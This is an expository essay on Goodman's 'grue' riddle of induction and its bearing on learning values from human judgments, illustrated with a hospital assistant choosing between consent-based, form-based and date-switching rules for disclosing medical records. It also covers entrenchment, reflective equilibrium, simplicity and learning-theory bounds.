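# Extending Human Value Judgments to New Cases: Projectible and Gerrymandered Rules

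## Many rules fit the same approvals

In value learning, people try to give an AI system standards of conduct by training it on human judgments instead of writing the standards down. They judge which particular actions are acceptable, or which of two is better, and the system must then act in situations that nobody has judged. Extending a rule from judged cases to unjudged ones is called projection. It is a kind of induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones, and it has the same old problem. Any finite set of judgments fits a vast number of rules, and those rules give different answers about the next case.

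The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) gave this difficulty its modern form with an invented colour word, "grue". A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and not of others. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect it to hold in unobserved cases, and the term also applies to rules. It is hard to say which rules are projectible and why.

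### Learning from human judgments

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex for simple rules. Someone who cannot state the rule behind an intuition may still be able to judge a particular case. The essay therefore proposes asking people which actions and outcomes are better or worse in many particular cases, training a model on their answers, and relying on that model to generalise to other situations.

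The established way to do this for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores how good any piece of text is. Finally, they have the language model produce many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

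The scores come from comparisons. A person sees a request x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. In the usual formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the reward model r predicts the choice like this:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Only the comparisons people made constrain the scores, but the reward model gives a score to every answer to every request. A reward model can also be trained on plain approvals and refusals instead of comparisons, and it too will score answers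 that nobody judged.

Human feedback is now one part of a longer training process. In the late-2026 edition of the book, Lambert places it alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Models also supply many of the preference labels that people used to provide. Academic comparisons find these labels about as good as human ones, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Using a model as the judge makes little difference to the question of projection, since its recorded verdicts are also finite.

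A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. Some shifts have outside causes, such as the arrival of a new type of request. Training against a reward model can also cause a shift, because it moves the language model toward the highest-scoring answers, which may be unlike any that people compared. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training can over-optimise it.

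### Three rules for one set of verdicts

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that handles requests to disclose medical records. It learns from 1,000 requests that the staff have judged. In every request they approved, the patient had consented and a signed form was on file. In every request they refused, the patient had not consented and there was no form. All 1,000 requests came in before some date t, which still lies in the future. At least three rules fit these verdicts perfectly:

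- The consent rule: disclose if the patient consented, and otherwise refuse.
- The form rule: disclose if a signed form is on file, and otherwise refuse.
- The date rule: before t, disclose if the patient consented and otherwise refuse; from t onward, disclose if the patient did not consent and otherwise refuse.

The consent rule is the one the staff meant. The form rule is a proxy rule. It uses an ordinary, projectible feature that accompanied the intended feature in the judged cases, but either feature can occur without the other. The date rule is a gerrymandered rule, named after the electoral districts that politicians draw in contorted shapes. It fits the judged cases, but the way it groups requests gives no reason to expect the pattern to continue.

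An engineer who trained the assistant on 800 of the requests and held back 200 as a test could not find out which rule it had acquired. All three rules get 200 out of 200. They part only on requests of a sort that the pile does not contain:

| New request | Consent rule | Form rule | Date rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before t: forged form, no consent | refuse | disclose | refuse |
| Before t: consent by telephone, no form | disclose | refuse | disclose |
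| After t: consent and a genuine form | disclose | disclose | refuse |
| After t: no consent, no form | refuse | refuse | disclose |
| After t: forged form, no consent | refuse | disclose | disclose |

### Counting the rules that fit

These three rules are a tiny sample of those that fit. Suppose m possible requests remain unjudged and each can receive one of two verdicts. A rule that agrees with the staff on every judged request can still give either verdict on each unjudged one, so there are 2ᵐ ways to extend the judgments, all of which fit the data. Ten unjudged requests allow 1,024 extensions. If the assistant's record of a request consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible requests. If the staff have judged 1,000 of them, 1,047,576 remain, and the number of extensions has more than 315,000 digits.

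Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version, for any number of possible verdicts, and add a more damaging result: the rules that fit the judged cases divide evenly among the possible verdicts on any unjudged case. Here, the next record is disclosed under exactly half of the 2ᵐ extensions and withheld under the other half. A statistician who began by giving every possible rule the same probability would therefore assign a 50% probability to disclosure on every new request, however many old ones the staff had judged.

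Their worked example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that the function returns its input, so it sends 0 to 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits just as well, because the added product is zero at the three observed points. This function sends 0 to 9. In general, a sensible rule becomes gerrymandered when someone adds something to it that has no effect on any case checked so far. The date rule is built the same way, with a clause that has no effect until t.

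Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. Each property has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six. The other two can each be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever a learner predicts for those two bowls, it is right about both in one possibility, wrong about both in another, and right about only one in the remaining two. Averaged over the four possibilities, every learner therefore has an error of 1/2, the same as guessing. The computer scientist David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems in the 1990s, drew the very strong conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

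Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reject that conclusion. The average of 1/2 depends on giving all four possibilities equal weight, which in effect assumes that learning is impossible. They keep the more modest claim that no learner can work from data alone. Each must favour some extensions over others before the data arrive, and this prior leaning is its inductive bias. The figure of 2ᵐ therefore means that any reason for preferring the consent rule to its rivals must come from something besides fit to the 1,000 verdicts, but it doesn't prove that value learning must fail.

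Experience can refine a bias toward rules like the consent rule, which have presumably worked well on earlier problems, but it needs an initial bias to work on. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this with a second counting argument. They treat each earlier problem as a single data point, and the mapping from problems to solutions as one more thing to learn. Among the mappings that fit the solved problems, every possible solution to the next problem is equally represented. They also give the argument an evolutionary form, using an infinite population of creatures that are each wired to compute one function and die if they give a wrong answer on the day's input. After three days, every survivor gets the three past inputs right. But if the starting population held all functions in equal numbers, the survival rate on the fourth day is no better than chance.

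### Grue, and what Goodman added to Hume

Goodman made this point with emeralds. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he introduced "grue" as a predicate that applies to "all things examined before t just in case they are green" and to other things just in case they are blue. (*Goodman's original definition of grue* collects the wording from different editions.) If every emerald examined before time t has been green, then every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they contradict each other about emeralds first examined after t, which must be blue if they are grue.

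Retellings of Goodman's definition of "grue" are often inaccurate. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives it as "green before time t or blue after time t", which suggests stones that change colour. Goodman's definition depends on when someone examines a thing, and he later wrote that nothing has to change from green to blue to remain grue. If all emeralds are grue, the ones examined before t are green and the rest are blue. The colour-changing version raises much the same riddle, as Goodman noted, but it adds a complication that the argument does not need.

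The date rule has the same structure as grue. The patient's consent corresponds to green, the lack of consent to blue, and the arrival of a request to the examination of an emerald.

David Hume raised an older, related problem in 1739 when he asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. We can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow will be different, and citing the past success of such expectations already assumes that the future will resemble the past. According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), Goodman accepts that the justification Hume wanted does not exist, and instead asks why people treat some statements as legitimate conjectures but not others that the data support equally well.

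Even a complete answer to Hume's question would leave Goodman's open. If we knew that the future will resemble the past, we would still need to know in which respects. If the emeralds found after t are green, they resemble the earlier ones in being green but differ from them in not being grue. If they are blue, they resemble the earlier ones in being grue but differ in colour. Either future resembles the past in some respect, so knowing only that there will be a resemblance rules out neither. Likewise, a guarantee that next year's correct verdicts will be like last year's doesn't tell the hospital what to do with a forged form, because refusing matches the old verdicts on consent and disclosing matches them on paperwork.

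Almost everyone can see that "grue" is the wrong word to project, but explaining why is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) quotes a letter of July 1947 in which Goodman admits that he cannot adequately define projectibility, though he can usually say whether a given predicate is projectible. (His eventual answer appealed to entrenchment, a predicate's record of use in past projections.) Similarly, the hospital's staff would reject the date rule at once, but might struggle to state a general test that rejects it and keeps the consent rule.

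### What more verdicts can remove

Collecting more judgments does not settle how to decide the requests that remain unjudged. Each new judgment removes exactly half of the remaining extensions, since half of them gave the other verdict. In the example with 20 yes-or-no facts, another 1,000 judged requests only bring the exponent down from 1,047,576 to 1,046,576, and the surviving rules still split evenly over every request that is left. A single rule remains only when m reaches zero, at which point there are no unjudged requests to project to.

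The kind of case matters more than the number. Suppose the staff judge 10,000 more requests, all before t, and in each one consent and a signed form are either both present or both absent. The consent rule, the form rule and the date rule all still fit every judgment. The first ordinary request after t rules out the date rule, but not similar rules that switch a week or a year later.

If the staff refuse to disclose when a form is forged, that single new kind of case eliminates the form rule, which no number of familiar cases could do. Rival rules still remain. For example, "Disclose if there is a form on file that nobody forged" fits that refusal, but it would also prevent disclosure for a patient who consented by telephone.

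### Gerrymandered rules and proxy rules

The form rule and the date rule are easy to mistake for examples of the same fault, a failure to generalise. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, come close to treating them that way. They introduce grue and say that learning theory deals with it by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. They then discuss a classifier, published in 2016, that picked out criminals from portraits with high accuracy. A rebuttal found that it was sorting the portraits by whether the person frowned. Deng and Varzi close by advising practitioners to stay open to cases where emeralds are "actually 'grue' instead of 'green'".

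Unlike grue, though, frowning is an ordinary feature, and a classifier that detects frowns in old portraits will detect them in new ones. Frowns will keep predicting the label as long as the new portraits come from the same sources as the old. But like the form rule, the classifier relies on a correlation that can fail, so it mislabels a frowning person who isn't a criminal.

The two faulty rules differ in how much the judged cases support them. The 1,000 verdicts give some reason to expect that requests with a form on file will deserve approval, since forms exist to record consent and few people forge them. A sensible new clerk who read the same cases might adopt the form rule and usually be right. But the cases give no reason to expect that, from t onward, a patient's consent will count against disclosure.

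How strange a network's error looks to people is a poor guide to which fault the network has. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the label a trained network gives them. In the best-known case, a network labeled an altered picture of a panda a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first supposed that the networks had learned noise peculiar to their training images, which would be close to gerrymandering. Buckner reports 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues that gave evidence against this. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on ordinary new ones. When the experimenters removed from the training images the features suspected of causing the errors, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural pictures. So the features carry over to new cases, even though people cannot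 see them.

Buckner does not conclude that such features are the right ones to use. Some may be artifacts, by-products of how a system processes its input that still help with prediction. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was but is not an object in the scene. Whether to rely on a predictive feature depends on the purpose, which in value learning is to follow what the judges were approving. Ilyas and colleagues measured predictive success on ordinary new cases, which does not show whether a feature serves that purpose.

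Proxy rules and gerrymandered rules also need different remedies. To rule out a proxy rule, someone has to notice that two features have always occurred together, find or invent a case that separates them, and have people judge it. There may be many possible proxies, but each can be tested this way. Gerrymandered rules can't be eliminated one at a time, because there is always another, so only the learner's inductive bias can exclude them as a group. That bias gives little protection against the form rule, which is no odder than the consent rule.

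A single error may not show which wrong rule the assistant is following. If it discloses a record after t when the form is forged, both the form rule and the date rule explain the error. Further errors show which rule it is. An assistant following the form rule will keep disclosing records when forms are forged and refusing when they are missing, whatever the date. An assistant following the date rule will start at t to refuse requests from patients whose consent and forms are both in order.

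## Entrenchment and simplicity as tests of a rule

If only a learner's inductive bias can exclude gerrymandered rules, that bias must distinguish them from sensible ones. The date rule mentions a date and amounts to two rules joined together, while the consent rule is short and mentions no date. It seems, then, that a learner could exclude the date rule by avoiding rules that mention particular times, or by preferring rules with fewer parts. Goodman objected that the results of both tests depend on the language in which the rules are written.

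### The symmetry argument

Goodman paired "grue" with another invented word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Imagine people who grew up with these two words and have none for green or blue. We would have to tell them that a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. For them, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date and joins two conditions.

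In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that induction should use only "purely qualitative" predicates, meaning those we can explain without naming a particular time, place or object. "Green" seems to pass this test and "grue" seems to fail it. Goodman answered that this holds only for people who start from green and blue. People who start from grue and bleen need a date to explain "green" but not "grue".

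The hospital's rules have the same symmetry. A request has "gronsent" if it arrives before t and the patient consented, or if it arrives at t or later and the patient did not consent.

| Request | Consent? | Gronsent? |
|---|---|---|
| Before t, patient agreed | yes | yes |
| Before t, patient did not agree | no | no |
| From t onward, patient agreed | yes | no |
| From t onward, patient did not agree | no | yes |

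The same formula translates in both directions. Let c be 1 if the patient consented and 0 if not, let g do the same for gronsent, and let d be 1 if the request arrives from t onward and 0 if it arrives earlier. Then:

g = c ⊕ d and c = g ⊕ d

The symbol ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. For someone who has the word "gronsent" but not "consent", the date rule is "disclose if the request has gronsent, and otherwise refuse". The consent rule is clumsier to state, as "before t, disclose if the request has gronsent and otherwise refuse; from t onward, disclose if it has no gronsent and otherwise refuse".

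The wording of the two rules doesn't show that people can see consent directly but not gronsent. We might object that we need a calendar to tell whether a request has gronsent, but Goodman's imagined speakers would object that they see gronsent directly and need a calendar to work out consent. We may doubt that anyone could see gronsent directly, but that doubt is about people and their instruments.

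The two rules are still not equally good. Goodman (1984) calls the inference to green emeralds valid and the inference to grue emeralds invalid, although both start from true evidence and have the same logical form. The symmetry argument defeats only tests that rely on wording alone. Goodman instead considered how people have used the words.

### Goodman's theory of projection

The theory first appeared in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in 1955. Goodman revised it in 1970 with Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler, and the book's fourth edition (1983) contains the revised version. The theory deals with hypotheses of the form "All A are B". A hypothesis is supported if someone has found a positive instance, such as a green emerald for "All emeralds are green". It is violated if someone has found a negative instance, and exhausted if no instances remain to be checked. People actually project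 a hypothesis when they adopt it while it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

A predicate becomes more entrenched each time people actually project a hypothesis that uses it, whether or not the hypothesis turns out to be right. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" never. Strictly, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, so a new word for exactly the same class, such as a French translation of "green", is as entrenched as the old one.

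Many supported, unviolated and unexhausted hypotheses contradict one another, and Goodman uses entrenchment to choose between them. A hypothesis overrides one it conflicts with if it is clearly better entrenched and does not conflict with a third hypothesis that is better entrenched still. A hypothesis is projectible if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden, and unprojectible if it is overridden itself. If it conflicts with another hypothesis and neither is overridden, Goodman calls it nonprojectible, and the choice between the two remains open.

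Each of the hospital's rules contains two hypotheses of this form. The consent rule consists of "Every request with consent deserves disclosure" and "Every request without consent deserves refusal", and the other two rules split the same way. Every approval is a positive instance of all three hypotheses about disclosure, and every refusal is a positive instance of all three about refusal. So all six are supported, none is violated, and none is exhausted while there are requests left to judge.

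The date rule and the consent rule conflict over every request that arrives from t onward. If the patient has not consented, for example, the request has gronsent, so the date rule favours disclosure while the consent rule favours refusal. People have projected "consent" from old cases to new ones for centuries, in medicine, contract and property, but nobody has projected "gronsent". The consent rule therefore overrides the date rule, and we can establish this before t.

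This test does not eliminate the form rule, because "has a signed form on file" is also a well-entrenched predicate. Banks, courts and clerks draw conclusions from signed paperwork every day. The form rule and the consent rule conflict over forged forms and over consent by telephone, but neither is clearly better entrenched, so neither overrides the other. Both are therefore nonprojectible, including the one the staff meant. The assistant could still project what the two rules agree on, that requests with both consent and a form deserve disclosure, but it would have no answer for a forged form. This result seems about right for an assistant that has seen only those 1,000 verdicts.

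### Help from neighbouring cases

Goodman added two refinements for predicates that have rarely been projected themselves. One is inherited entrenchment. Suppose the hospital begins to accept consent through a telephone app. Nobody has yet projected "consented through the app", but the class of such requests is one of the classes to which the broader predicate "way of giving consent" applies, and people have often projected from one way of giving consent to another. Goodman calls the broader predicate a parent of the new one, and the new predicate inherits some of its parent's entrenchment. Inherited entrenchment matters only when we cannot choose between predicates by their own records of projection.

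The other refinement concerns hypotheses. In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags from a stack of bags of marbles and finds that each contained marbles of a single colour. They then draw one red marble from another bag in the stack, B. That single marble is good evidence that all the marbles in B are red, because of a broader hypothesis, "Every bag in the stack is uniform in colour". Goodman calls this an overhypothesis.

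An overhypothesis could help with the form rule. Other departments of the hospital judge requests too, for instance to operate, take photographs or keep tissue samples. Suppose that in each department the verdicts followed the patient's agreement, even in emergencies when there was no time for paperwork. Then "In every department, the verdict follows the patient's agreement" is a supported overhypothesis, and it favours the consent rule for records too. But only the emergencies favour agreement over paperwork. If the two had gone together in every department, an overhypothesis about paperwork would have just as much support.

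Overhypotheses also need an initial bias, which entrenchment has to provide. The emptied bags also fit the overhypothesis "Every bag opened before t is uniform in colour, and every other bag is mixed", and only its odd predicate's poor record of past projection counts against it.

### What the critics found

Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) argued that entrenchment does not solve the riddle, using one kind of counterexample against the whole theory and another against particular parts of it. Goodman and his co-authors simplified the theory in 1970. In 1974 Andrzej Zabludowski argued that practically any hypothesis conflicts with some equally well-entrenched rival, so that nothing counts as projectible. Goodman and Joseph Ullian disputed this in 1975.

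Whether or not the general argument succeeds, a similar problem arises in the hospital case. Perhaps every patient who consented also had a blue sticker on the folder and a clerk's initials on the request. "Has a blue sticker" and "has a clerk's initials" use ordinary words with a long history of use. Each feature yields another rule that fits all 1,000 verdicts and that the consent rule does not clearly override. So the theory can exclude millions of gerrymandered rules but cannot choose among the few plain ones that remain.

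The record itself is also open to question, because everything that people have called "green" so far is something they examined before t. Saul Kripke later asked what makes it true that they meant green and not something like grue.

A more practical objection is that a rule of sticking to old words would stop inquiry. Goodman recognized this and insisted that useful new predicates, such as "radioactive" once was, must not be ruled out merely because they are new. His theory protects them up to a point, because it counts poor entrenchment against a predicate only when that predicate conflicts with a much better entrenched one.

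Sometimes, though, a new predicate does conflict with an old one and people come to prefer the new one. Until the 1950s, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working almost always soon lost their heartbeat too. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible for the heart to keep beating. "The heart has stopped" was by far the better entrenched predicate, so a learner following Goodman's rule would have projected it and counted every ventilated patient with a beating heart as alive. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death, and many countries now do. People changed the rule by thinking about the new cases, despite the long use of the old predicate.

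### Entrenched and unjust

The most serious objection for value learning is that some of the best-entrenched predicates have been unjust. For centuries people used rank, caste and race to decide who could own land, who could marry whom and whose testimony a court would hear. These predicates are not gerrymandered, and using them would have helped anyone predict the verdicts of the time.

An American court once extended such a category to people the law had not named. In the 1850s a California statute barred Black, mixed-race and Native American people from testifying for or against a white person, but it did not mention the Chinese. In *People v. Hall* (1854) the state's Supreme Court had to decide whether Chinese witnesses could testify against George Hall, a white man convicted of murdering a Chinese miner. The court reasoned in part that "black" contrasted with "white" and so included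 everyone who was not white. It excluded the testimony and overturned the conviction. The judges projected an entrenched predicate to a new case, and their ruling added another projection to its record.

Entrenchment alone seems to give no grounds for condemning that ruling. Goodman writes that the rightness of a category "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment", and that for his purposes it does not matter why some categories became entrenched and others did not. *Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast* reads his response to the riddle as a turn to conventionalism, which bases standards on shared practice instead of on logic alone. Relying on shared practice may be harmless with emeralds, but with race it matters a great deal why the category became entrenched, because the people it harmed had little say in the practice.

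Part of the difficulty is that predicting whether a court would exclude a witness is easily confused with judging whether it should. Race was a good guide to the prediction. A value learner has to make the judgment, and past exclusions are evidence for that only to the extent that the judges were responding to what mattered. Goodman built his theory for hypotheses that observation can later check. If emeralds found after t turn out to be blue, somebody will notice. No similar observation reveals that a verdict about a witness was wrong, and if later judges use the same category, their verdicts will appear to confirm it.

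### Adjusting rules and verdicts to each other

Goodman's theory does allow for change, and he describes entrenchment as the result of "inertia modified by invention". He gives a fuller account in the chapter of the 1955 book that introduces the riddle, where he asks what justifies any rule of inference, even in deductive logic. He answers that we justify particular inferences by showing that they follow the rules, and the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admits that this is circular, but he thinks the circle is virtuous because rules and accepted inferences can correct each other.

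John Rawls brought the method into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which our principles and our judgments about cases fit together. He counted only "considered" judgments, which people make with confidence and when they are not frightened and do not stand to gain.

The method is a more effective test of the form rule than entrenchment. Once someone thinks of a forged form, the staff find the rule's verdict unacceptable and drop the rule. Similarly, a Californian of the 1850s could have noticed that the bar on Chinese testimony let a murderer go free whenever the only witnesses were Chinese, and that this conflicted with the belief that courts should punish murder whoever the victim is. He would then have had to give up either the bar or the belief. The method therefore lets people revise even a deeply entrenched moral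 category, and it explains how they might do so by relying on other beliefs they already hold.

But the revision has to start with a judgment that somebody already holds. If all the participants are content with the verdicts of a caste system, their rules and verdicts already agree, and there is nothing to adjust. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made a similar objection about ordinary reasoning in 1980. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy of believing that a roulette wheel is due for black after a run of red, and on reflection they also accept the general rule behind it, so Goodman's account would count them as justified. Rawls's restriction to considered judgments helps against fear and self-interest, but it does little against a prejudice that people hold calmly and don't gain from. Including more people as judges would help more, especially if they included those affected by the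 verdicts.

Training a reward model carries out only half of this process. It changes the model to fit the recorded verdicts, but does not change the verdicts to fit a principle. The training formula treats choices as probabilistic, so many verdicts may outweigh a few stray ones. But it cannot distinguish a consistent injustice from a pattern the model should learn, so correcting the record requires someone willing to say that the approvals themselves were wrong.

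### Simplicity and the choice of language

Simplicity is the usual alternative to entrenchment. It seems to free induction from human habits, since a rule's length does not depend on what people did in the past. The standard measure of simplicity is description length, the number of binary digits (bits) in the shortest statement of a rule in some fixed language. A learner can then give each rule a starting probability that halves with every extra bit.

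The phrase "in some fixed language" lets the symmetry argument back in. Fortunately, there is a limit to the damage. For any two general-purpose programming languages P and Q, and any object x, a theorem gives:

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

Here K_P(x) is the length of the shortest program in P that produces x, and K_Q(x) is the same for Q. The constant c is the length of a translator from one language to the other, so it depends on the two languages but not on x. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies the idea to grue. Speakers of the grue language can define "green" once and then use it as freely as we do, so their vocabulary adds only a fixed number of bits. He concludes that grue is a "small-n effect", which matters less as the learning problems become larger and more complicated.

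That is reassuring about learning in general, but not about any particular choice between green and grue. Suppose that in English the clause about t adds 20 bits to the consent rule. A learner that thinks in English then begins with odds of 2²⁰, or about a million, to one in favour of the consent rule over the date rule. If the extra clause adds as many bits in the gronsent language, a learner that thinks in that language begins with the same odds in favour of the date rule. Both rules fit all 1,000 verdicts equally well, so the verdicts don't change the odds. The 20 bits therefore determine which rule each learner favours, even though they may be few compared with the length of a whole body of knowledge.

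But verdicts from after t would quickly overcome the wrong vocabulary. Suppose the staff make mistakes in 5% of cases, independently. Each verdict that agrees with the consent rule and not the date rule is then 19 times as probable if the consent rule is correct, so five such verdicts are enough to reverse odds of a million to one against it. The choice of language therefore matters most when the judged cases don't distinguish between the rules.

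Aaronson does not claim to have solved the riddle. If we choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world", he writes, we should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions, but why green goes with the grain and grue against it is a question about the world more than about language. (W. V. Quine looked for the answer in natural kinds and in an inborn sense of similarity.)

He also points out an exception to the reassuring result. If two languages differ in what they can express, the gap in length may be exponential instead of constant. To someone who doesn't know differential equations, Newton's mechanics would be a huge table of numbers, no simpler than the old astronomy of epicycles. The hospital's assistant could be in this position if it couldn't form the concept of a patient agreeing under pressure. It might have to store a long list of situations in which a signature doesn't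 count, and a sound moral rule would look to it like an arbitrary set of exceptions.

### What learning theory adds

Learning theory explains why a preference for short rules is useful at all. Aaronson presents a theorem that goes back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Suppose a learner considers only a finite class H of rules, one of which is correct, and sees m cases drawn at random. Let ε be the rate of error that the learner will tolerate, and δ the risk of being misled by an unlucky sample. Then it is enough to have:

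m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

With that many cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits them all will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases from the same source. This is because a rule that is wrong more often than ε fits one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. Multiplying (1 − ε)ᵐ by the number of rules in H gives an upper limit on the probability that any such rule fits all m cases.

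The guarantee depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write one of them down. Suppose δ is 1% and the assistant considers only rules that fit into 100 bits, of which there are at most 2¹⁰⁰. Then 1,000 verdicts guarantee an error rate of no more than about 7.4%. The theorem is useful only if the set of rules is limited in some way. If the assistant considers every possible rule about 20 yes-or-no facts, the same guarantee takes nearly ten million verdicts, although there are only 1,048,576 possible requests.

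The theorem depends on how many rules are in the class, though, not on which ones. A speaker of the gronsent language can also collect 2¹⁰⁰ short rules, including the date rule, and get the same guarantee. The two guarantees don't contradict each other, because they cover only future cases drawn from the same source as the old ones. All 1,000 requests came in before t, and a source that produces only such requests never tests the date rule's second clause. The form rule passes for a similar reason, since that source contains no forged forms.

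Aaronson considers this the theorem's most serious drawback. He says the theorem describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any yet observed. In 2011 he called finding a mathematical theory of the second kind of learning an outstanding open problem.

A more general version of the theorem handles infinite classes of rules. It replaces the number of rules with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases to which the rules can assign every possible combination of verdicts. The class of rules that follow consent but reverse once, at some unknown date, has a VC dimension of 1, so a learner could find the date from a modest random sample if the sample included requests from before and after it. If the rules may reverse any number of times, the dimension is infinite, and for some sources no finite sample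 is enough. Learning theory thus gives a good reason to exclude unlimited reversals, but not to exclude a single reversal at a date that nobody has reached.

Aaronson notes that if the basic assumptions of modern cryptography hold, some rules have short descriptions but no efficient learner can work them out from examples, however many it sees.

### Tying simplicity to measurement

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* tries to remove simplicity's dependence on language. Anyone can pack a whole theory into a single invented quantity Ξ and restate the theory as "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a theory can be. The paper proposes comparing only restatements that keep the same things measurable with the same precision, and defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest of these.

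This helps against grue because a direct measurement must give a value with a single unbroken margin of error. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but a single reading is never "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose we examine a green emerald so close to t that we cannot tell from our clock whether t has passed. In terms of colour, the result is one small region around green. In terms of grue and bleen, it is two separate regions, because the stone is grue if t has not passed and bleen if it has. So we work out grue from a colour and a time rather than measuring it directly, and a theory of grue emeralds must include that extra step or its measurements will be less precise.

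Missing records also cause trouble long after t. If nobody wrote down when an emerald was first examined, we can see that it is green but cannot tell whether it is grue. The paper's example is a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory requires that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A new word for "everyone except those people" would make the theory's assumptions as short as the ordinary ones, but then researchers running a survey on any subject would have to ask whether each respondent had ever lived in Bielefeld.

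Gronsent has the same defect. A nurse who was in the room knows whether the patient agreed, but not whether the request had gronsent, unless someone recorded when the request arrived. Pointing to this defect answers the symmetry argument better than appealing to short words does, because it rests on what people can detect. It also partly supports the complaint about the calendar.

The proposal is meant to describe how scientists choose between theories, not to show that concise theories are more likely to be true. Its author tests it against choices on which scientists broadly agree. Moral categories fit it less well, because it is unclear what the margin of error on "cruel" would be and there are fewer settled choices to test against.

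The form rule creates a further difficulty because it is easier to check than the consent rule. Anyone can open the folder and see whether a form is on file, whereas consent depends on what the patient understood and whether anyone applied pressure. If ease of measurement counts towards simplicity, the form rule may well be simpler than the consent rule. Simplicity, which rules out the date rule, would then lead a learner towards the form rule, even though the form is only a proxy for consent.

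### What a model takes from human text

If entrenchment is a record of what people have projected, training a language model on human writing exposes it to a large part of that record. The model might inherit our preference for "consent" over "gronsent" without anyone designing it to, or it might learn only which words are common.

Goodman distinguished entrenchment from familiarity. A familiar predicate can be poorly entrenched if people use it often but seldom project it, and an unfamiliar one can be well entrenched if it picks out a class that people have often projected under another name. "Grue" is common in the philosophical literature, but almost always as an example of what not to project. "Tuesday" is a far more common word than "radioactive", but if every container a laboratory sealed last month was radioactive and arrived on a Tuesday, nobody would conclude that the laboratory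 should seal whatever arrives next Tuesday.

Laws, medical guidelines and arguments over hard cases show people extending old verdicts to new situations, and a model that predicts such text well must to some degree predict how they extend them. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) partly supports this view. It argues that a language model's predictions are inductive inferences, because training generalises from a vast number of passages to probabilistic laws about which words follow which. But such a law can reflect how people project verdicts onto new cases or just how they tend to phrase things.

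Some of a model's biases may not come from human habits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses experiments from 2024 with "impossible" languages, which break constraints that human languages seem to obey. Every impossible variant was harder for the models to learn than English, which the experimenters attributed to inductive biases that suit the structure of language. The paper compares such biases to soft priors, which make some patterns easier to learn without ruling out others. It does not suggest that models share all of our biases.

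Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured such leanings by giving three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asking by how many places, from 0 to 25, someone had shifted the alphabet to produce them. The strings encoded nothing, so all 26 answers were equally plausible, but every model had clear favourites, and the pattern differed from model to model. If the models had simply absorbed a common human record, their favourites should have been more alike. The result may not carry over to larger models or to moral categories, which people write about far more than ciphers.

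A fairer test would compare common predicates that people rarely project, such as happening on a Tuesday, with rarer ones that they often project, such as being radioactive. A model that had inherited entrenchment would extend the rarer predicate. That would make it good at judging gerrymandered rules, but human writing is also full of judgments based on signed forms, rank, caste and race. It also contains centuries of arguments against relying on rank, caste and race, and a learner that only counted past projections would miss the point of those arguments.

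## Similarity and natural kinds

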